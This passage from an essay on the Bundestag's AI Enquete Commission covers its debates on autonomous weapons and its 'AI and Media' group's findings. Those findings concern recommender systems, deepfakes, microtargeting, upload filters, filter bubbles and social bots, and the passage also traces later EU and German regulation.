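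Kreowski recommended that Germany work for an unrestricted international condemnation of autonomous weapons, renounce them itself and extend arms control to nearly autonomous drones. He expected his talk to have little influence on the commission. He found its members serious but partly attached to fixed positions and party interests, and he regretted that they did so much of their work behind closed doors.

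The group agreed that the world should condemn lethal autonomous weapons. The German word, *Ächtung*, can mean anything from moral condemnation to a legal ban, which probably made agreement easier. Members disagreed on whether negotiations should aim at a ban. They also noted that these weapons had no generally accepted international definition, which made the subject harder to deal with. Schröder nevertheless gave the trade unions' demand for a ban a green mark on his scorecard, which was too generous, at least for the project group.

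According to Kreowski, Bohn said at the hearing that the government wanted to prohibit autonomous attack weapons, but did not join the 26 states calling for a ban because it would then lose all influence on the ban's opponents. A weaker agreement that includes the major military powers might indeed prevent more harm than a strict treaty they ignore. But the opponents may never change their position, and the moderate states would then have given up their demand for nothing. Kreowski was surprised at how far he and Bohn agreed, but was plainly unconvinced by this argument.

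There is no record of which side Filipović took in the group. His criticism of the race for leadership in AI and of the Vatican's silence on global regulation suggests that he wants international rules, but it does not show whether he wants them to take the form of a ban.

Governments continued to discuss the question under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They were still negotiating the definition in spring 2026, according to the AfD's introduction to its questions in the Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026). On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, but left open whether the result will be legally binding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports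 that experts have two years to draw up a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

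## AI, media and public opinion

Filipović's other project group, "AI and Media", dealt with the subject of his Munich chair. It met from October 2019 to July 2020, and the Bundestag published its summary, which gives the majority's position, in September 2020. The group was more cautious on several points in its chapter of the final report than in the summary. Schröder and Röspel reprinted long passages from this chapter. The group considered the production and distribution of media content separately, and most of its worries about democracy concerned distribution.

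### How recommender systems select content

People can read only one news item at a time and have limited time for it, so somebody has to put the news in order. Newspaper editors did this by arranging sections in a fixed sequence and judging what was important within each. Search engines, social networks and news apps use recommender systems, software that filters and ranks content according to patterns in human behaviour. Many of these systems personalise the ranking by adapting it to what each user has clicked on or read before.

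Platforms use this behavioural data to pick the content most likely to increase engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time. The following example is much simpler than any real system and uses invented figures.

| Post | Chance that the user opens it | Minutes spent if opened | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the town's school budget | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| A friend's holiday photos | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
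| Angry video about the school budget | 30% | 3 | 0.9 |

A system that ranks posts by how long it expects the user to spend on them puts the video first and the report last. The calculation doesn't measure whether a post is true or important. If the user watches the video, the platform uses that data to rank similar videos higher next time. The outcome therefore depends on the user as well as the program, and the group thought that understanding it required looking at authors, software and users together.

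Newspapers also sell advertising and want attention, but the group saw an important difference in that newspapers have neither masses of personal behavioural data nor their own AI systems for targeting each reader. It granted that recommender systems give people new ways to join political discussions. The risk it saw was that the technology that suggests restaurants also arranges debates about elections, in spaces that companies design mainly to place advertising. In the final report, the group argued that marketing criteria contradict the basic conditions of communication, namely truthfulness, trust and a connection to reality.

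People aged 18 to 24 already got their news most often through personalised selection. Users, researchers and supervisory authorities could not see how the selection systems worked, and the group made several recommendations to change this.

### The recommendations

In 2020, automated journalism mostly meant using a program to insert names and numbers from a table of football results or weather data into stock phrases. The group first recommended a consistent, uniform label for AI-generated texts, because readers' trust in a report depends partly on the name of its author. It weakened this considerably in the final report, where it called a label "desirable" from the newsroom's point of view and said it was "conceivable" that lawmakers would extend existing rules on automated communication. It compared this with the rule for automated stock market reports, and suggested that a label might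 also state whether a person had edited the text, and who. It also wanted guidelines for AI in journalism similar to the German press code.

The second recommendation concerned deepfakes, audio or video recordings in which real people appear to say or do things they never did. People had manipulated film on computers since the 1990s, but AI made forgeries cheaper and much more convincing. The group proposed an independent body to help journalists, law enforcement, companies and political institutions verify media content. The existing expertise was scattered across research departments, newsrooms and the Federal Criminal Police Office. The group also wanted more money for research on detecting deepfakes.

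The group also demanded open interfaces to the large intermediaries, meaning the search engines, social networks and similar services that select and rank other people's content. A few mostly commercial companies hold the data that journalists need to inform the public, researchers need to measure effects, and market regulators need to do their job. The group wanted all three to have access, but did not specify who should get which data or what duties would come with it. These questions are difficult because records of what people read can reveal their political opinions.

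In political microtargeting, a campaign collects information about people, predicts which messages will work on them and shows them different advertisements accordingly. A party could promise tenants a rent cap and assure landlords that there won't be one, without either seeing the other's advertisement. The group recommended binding limits on the behavioural data that campaigns may use, comparable to the limits on personalised election mail. It also wanted users to be able to find out more about why they see a political advertisement online than they could offline.

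The group proposed these limits even though it called research into how microtargeting affects voting one of the most urgent tasks. The proposal is defensible because limits on personal data protect privacy even if the advertisements change few votes.

Finally, the group dealt with upload filters, which check content before a platform publishes it. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive obliges platforms to act against uploads of protected works without permission. The group considered the problem of recognising such works largely solved, since software can identify a known film or song even if somebody has mirrored the picture or added noise. But a match doesn't prove an infringement, because the uploader may have a licence or may be quoting a few seconds of the film in a review. The group therefore strongly advised against using such filters routinely without human review, to protect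 freedom of expression and information.

It judged hate speech filters similarly. They could sort comments in advance but were unreliable with irony, allusion, parody and quotation.

### The evidence on filter bubbles and social bots

In 2011 Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, warned that personalised recommendations could leave people in a "filter bubble", where they see only content that suits their existing opinions. The group blamed both algorithms and people's preference for like-minded company. It cited a University of Ulm study that found the greatest risk among people who get their news only from social media feeds.

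But according to Schröder and Röspel, the group did not accept Pariser's idea in its absolute form. It thought other features of communication on platforms might influence public opinion more than algorithmic filtering does. Nobody had yet systematically studied whether filter bubbles form on social media in Germany and Europe, or what their long-term effects might be. Showing people opposing views was not certain to help, because it could divide them further.

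The group concluded that the state should not regulate filter bubbles until researchers had reliably established their extent and effects. Until then, it relied mainly on media education for all ages and on providers telling users when they filter content. However, the companies hold much of the evidence, so those that refuse to share it could delay regulation indefinitely. The position therefore makes sense only together with the demand for open interfaces.

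Later work supports the group's doubts about filter bubbles. Parliament's technology assessment office studied how algorithms influence opinion, and the Bundestag printed its report in November 2022. According to the Bundestag's summary, *Einfluss von Algorithmen in digitalen Medien auf die Meinungsbildung*, fears of ubiquitous filter bubbles seemed "currently" unfounded.

The group was also sceptical about social bots, programs that post on social networks and can look partly human. Experts from science, the security authorities and civil society gave it very different answers. The group thought it technically very unlikely that a bot could influence a political debate by constantly posting automatically generated content, because debates depend heavily on context and people keep changing the terms they use, which the bots of the time could not follow. The available data were not good enough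 to show how great the threat was.

The group recommended, with hesitation, a duty to label accounts that use bots. No method could reliably identify bots, so people might wrongly assume that every account without a label belonged to a human.

In the same chapter, however, the group warned that AI systems could in theory produce large amounts of fake news quickly, and that this was especially risky in democratic processes. The two judgements are compatible only while machine-written posts are too clumsy to convince anyone.

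### Filipović's media ethics

Filipović had been interested in these questions long before the commission. In the subtitle of his contribution to *Die Enge der weiten Medienwelt*, Filipović (2013) asked whether algorithms threaten the freedom of public communication. In an article based on a talk to the German bishops, Filipović (2015) wrote that what mattered was using the new possibilities responsibly, and that the churches had a responsibility to use them too.

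During the commission's work, Filipović edited the media ethics journal *Communicatio Socialis* with Klaus-Dieter Altmeppen, a professor of journalism in Eichstätt. They devoted an issue, *Bedrohungen digitaler Öffentlichkeiten* (2019), to threats to digital public spheres. It included articles on threatened deliberation and algorithmic personalisation, and one by the editors on the responsibility of media companies. The theme shows what concerned Filipović, though he may not have agreed with every contributor.

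Filipović's own views are clearer in the short essay on corporate digital responsibility that he and Altmeppen published around 2020. They credit digitalisation with more transparency, participation, diversity and available information, but list its drawbacks as the power to shape opinion, coarser public debate, manipulation, journalism's loss of credibility, a fragmented public sphere and violations of privacy. They also describe data collection and personalised distribution as core elements of the digital media business. Most of this agrees with the group's diagnosis.

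Filipović and Altmeppen list fragmentation of the public among the existing problems, while the group wanted proof of filter bubbles before the state acted. These positions don't quite contradict each other, because the public can also fragment without algorithms when people choose among many more outlets.

They also differ on the remedy. Filipović and Altmeppen's essay describes corporate digital responsibility as a voluntary commitment by companies to follow rules based on values where the law no longer spells out what to do. The group also considered voluntary codes, but wanted mandatory limits on microtargeting. A company could accept both by obeying the limits and using even less data than the law allows. But voluntary commitments are weakest when keeping them would reduce a company's income. A platform that ranks the school budget report above the angry video may lose viewing time,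 and therefore income, to a competitor that doesn't. Filipović and Altmeppen present their concept as a tool for companies that are unsure how to act, which is a different problem from knowing what is right and finding it too expensive.

Their essay also goes beyond the group's findings, which concentrated on news, opinion and markets. They argue that digital media change everyday culture, including habits such as swiping on a phone, and how people make sense of what they do. The essay does not mention social bots, deepfakes, upload filters or labels for AI texts. It is only a few pages long and mainly about companies, so these omissions are little evidence of what Filipović thought of those subjects.

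Filipović shared the group's concern for public broadcasting, which it wanted to remain relevant to every age group and social class. The group also wanted people to be able to find content from publishers, public broadcasters and other quality media on all networks. Filipović (2019) likewise stressed in *Öffentlichkeitsbegriff und Gemeinwohlrelevanz des öffentlich-rechtlichen Rundfunks* that public broadcasters neither can nor should be alone in providing their benefits to society, since the press and private broadcasters have a similar task.

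### Did the commission have answers for journalism?

Writing in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World* in November 2020, Julia Hoffmann (2020) argued in *Nicht besonders clever* that the commission had found no convincing answers to the questions AI raises for journalism, and that none of its project groups had developed concrete measures. The media group suggested changes to competition law and possibly a digital tax to preserve media diversity, but did not explain what the tax would look like. Members had also failed to agree on the SPD's proposal for an "algorithm TÜV", an inspection body for algorithms named after the organisations that test German cars.

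Hoffmann was right about the tax. In the final report, the group said that it should fall on the AI-based services of platforms and social media companies, which take a disproportionate share of advertising. In the passages on the tax, the group gave no rate and did not say whether newsrooms would receive any of the money. The group also predicted that automation and cost pressure might destroy media jobs. It proposed indirect remedies, such as more public data for journalists.

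The group named the people who should have access to platform data and the users of the proposed verification body, and it took a clear position on upload filters. The charge that it offered no concrete measures therefore goes too far. These measures would help journalists investigate platforms and expose forgeries, but the criticism is fair insofar as they would not pay journalists' salaries.

Hoffmann also reported that Die Linke was the only party group to abstain on the final report. Petra Sitte, who had sat in the media group with Filipović, complained that the report defined Germany's development only in terms of competition with the United States and China. Earlier that year, Filipović had criticised the international race for leadership in AI.

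### What has changed since 2020

The group's judgement on automated writing has aged worst. The group believed that machines could produce only short, standardised texts from dense data, and that research, conversations with informants, reporting from the scene and committed commentary would remain human work for the time being. Despite her criticism, Hoffmann agreed that no machine could write a clever commentary. Language models now write commentaries on any subject in seconds and do much of the research. They still can't report from the scene, and informants may not want to confide in them.

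In the *KI Reifegrad Report 2025* (2025), a survey by the German publishers' association BDZV and the AI supplier Retresco, 96 per cent of the companies questioned used AI in everyday editorial work. These uses can include tasks such as research, so the figure doesn't show how many articles AI writes. Burchardt, another former member of the group, later wrote a guide for media organisations with Schmeier and Schmitt. It opens with the motto that AI is only a tool, "but what a tool".

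The group's technical argument, its main reason for thinking social bots very unlikely to sway debates, no longer holds either. A bot built on a language model can follow a discussion, answer the previous speaker and pick up new slang. This does not prove that bots sway debates, since people may ignore them or distrust strangers online.

The advice on upload filters has held up better. Today's models are far better at recognising irony or parody, but even a more capable model could not detect a licence that exists only in somebody's email. The group's warning about deepfakes has also proved right. A parliamentary committee noted in its foreword to a report on deepfakes, printed by the Bundestag, that some members of parliament had had their image or voice misused.

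EU law now covers part of what the group wanted. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, anyone who publishes an AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The group's summary had called for a uniform label, but a newspaper whose editors check every AI draft needs none. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them, and providers must mark synthetic content so that machines can recognise it. This makes honest use easier to detect, but anyone running a covert bot network will avoid models that leave such marks.

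Germany also has its own duty to label bots. The state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasting and online media, still find this duty unclear. Their joint organisation, die medienanstalten (2026), recommended simpler wording so that users can tell immediately whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. It also noted that the merger rules in the Interstate Media Treaty, the German states' joint media law, cover only private broadcasting, although the European Media Freedom Act requires checks on media mergers in general. The project group had already complained in 2020 that the law on media concentration was out of date.

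The group also feared for media diversity because voice assistants usually give only one result. This concern has become more urgent now that chatbots answer questions about the news in the same way. A legal opinion published by die medienanstalten examines AI-generated answers under the AI Act and competition law, including how to enforce the law and organise payment.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes close to the group's proposal on access to data. It requires very large platforms and search engines to give approved researchers the data they need to study systemic risks, such as harm to public debate and elections. It also lets regulators demand data to check whether companies obey the law. The Act gives no comparable right to journalists, whom the group had named first.
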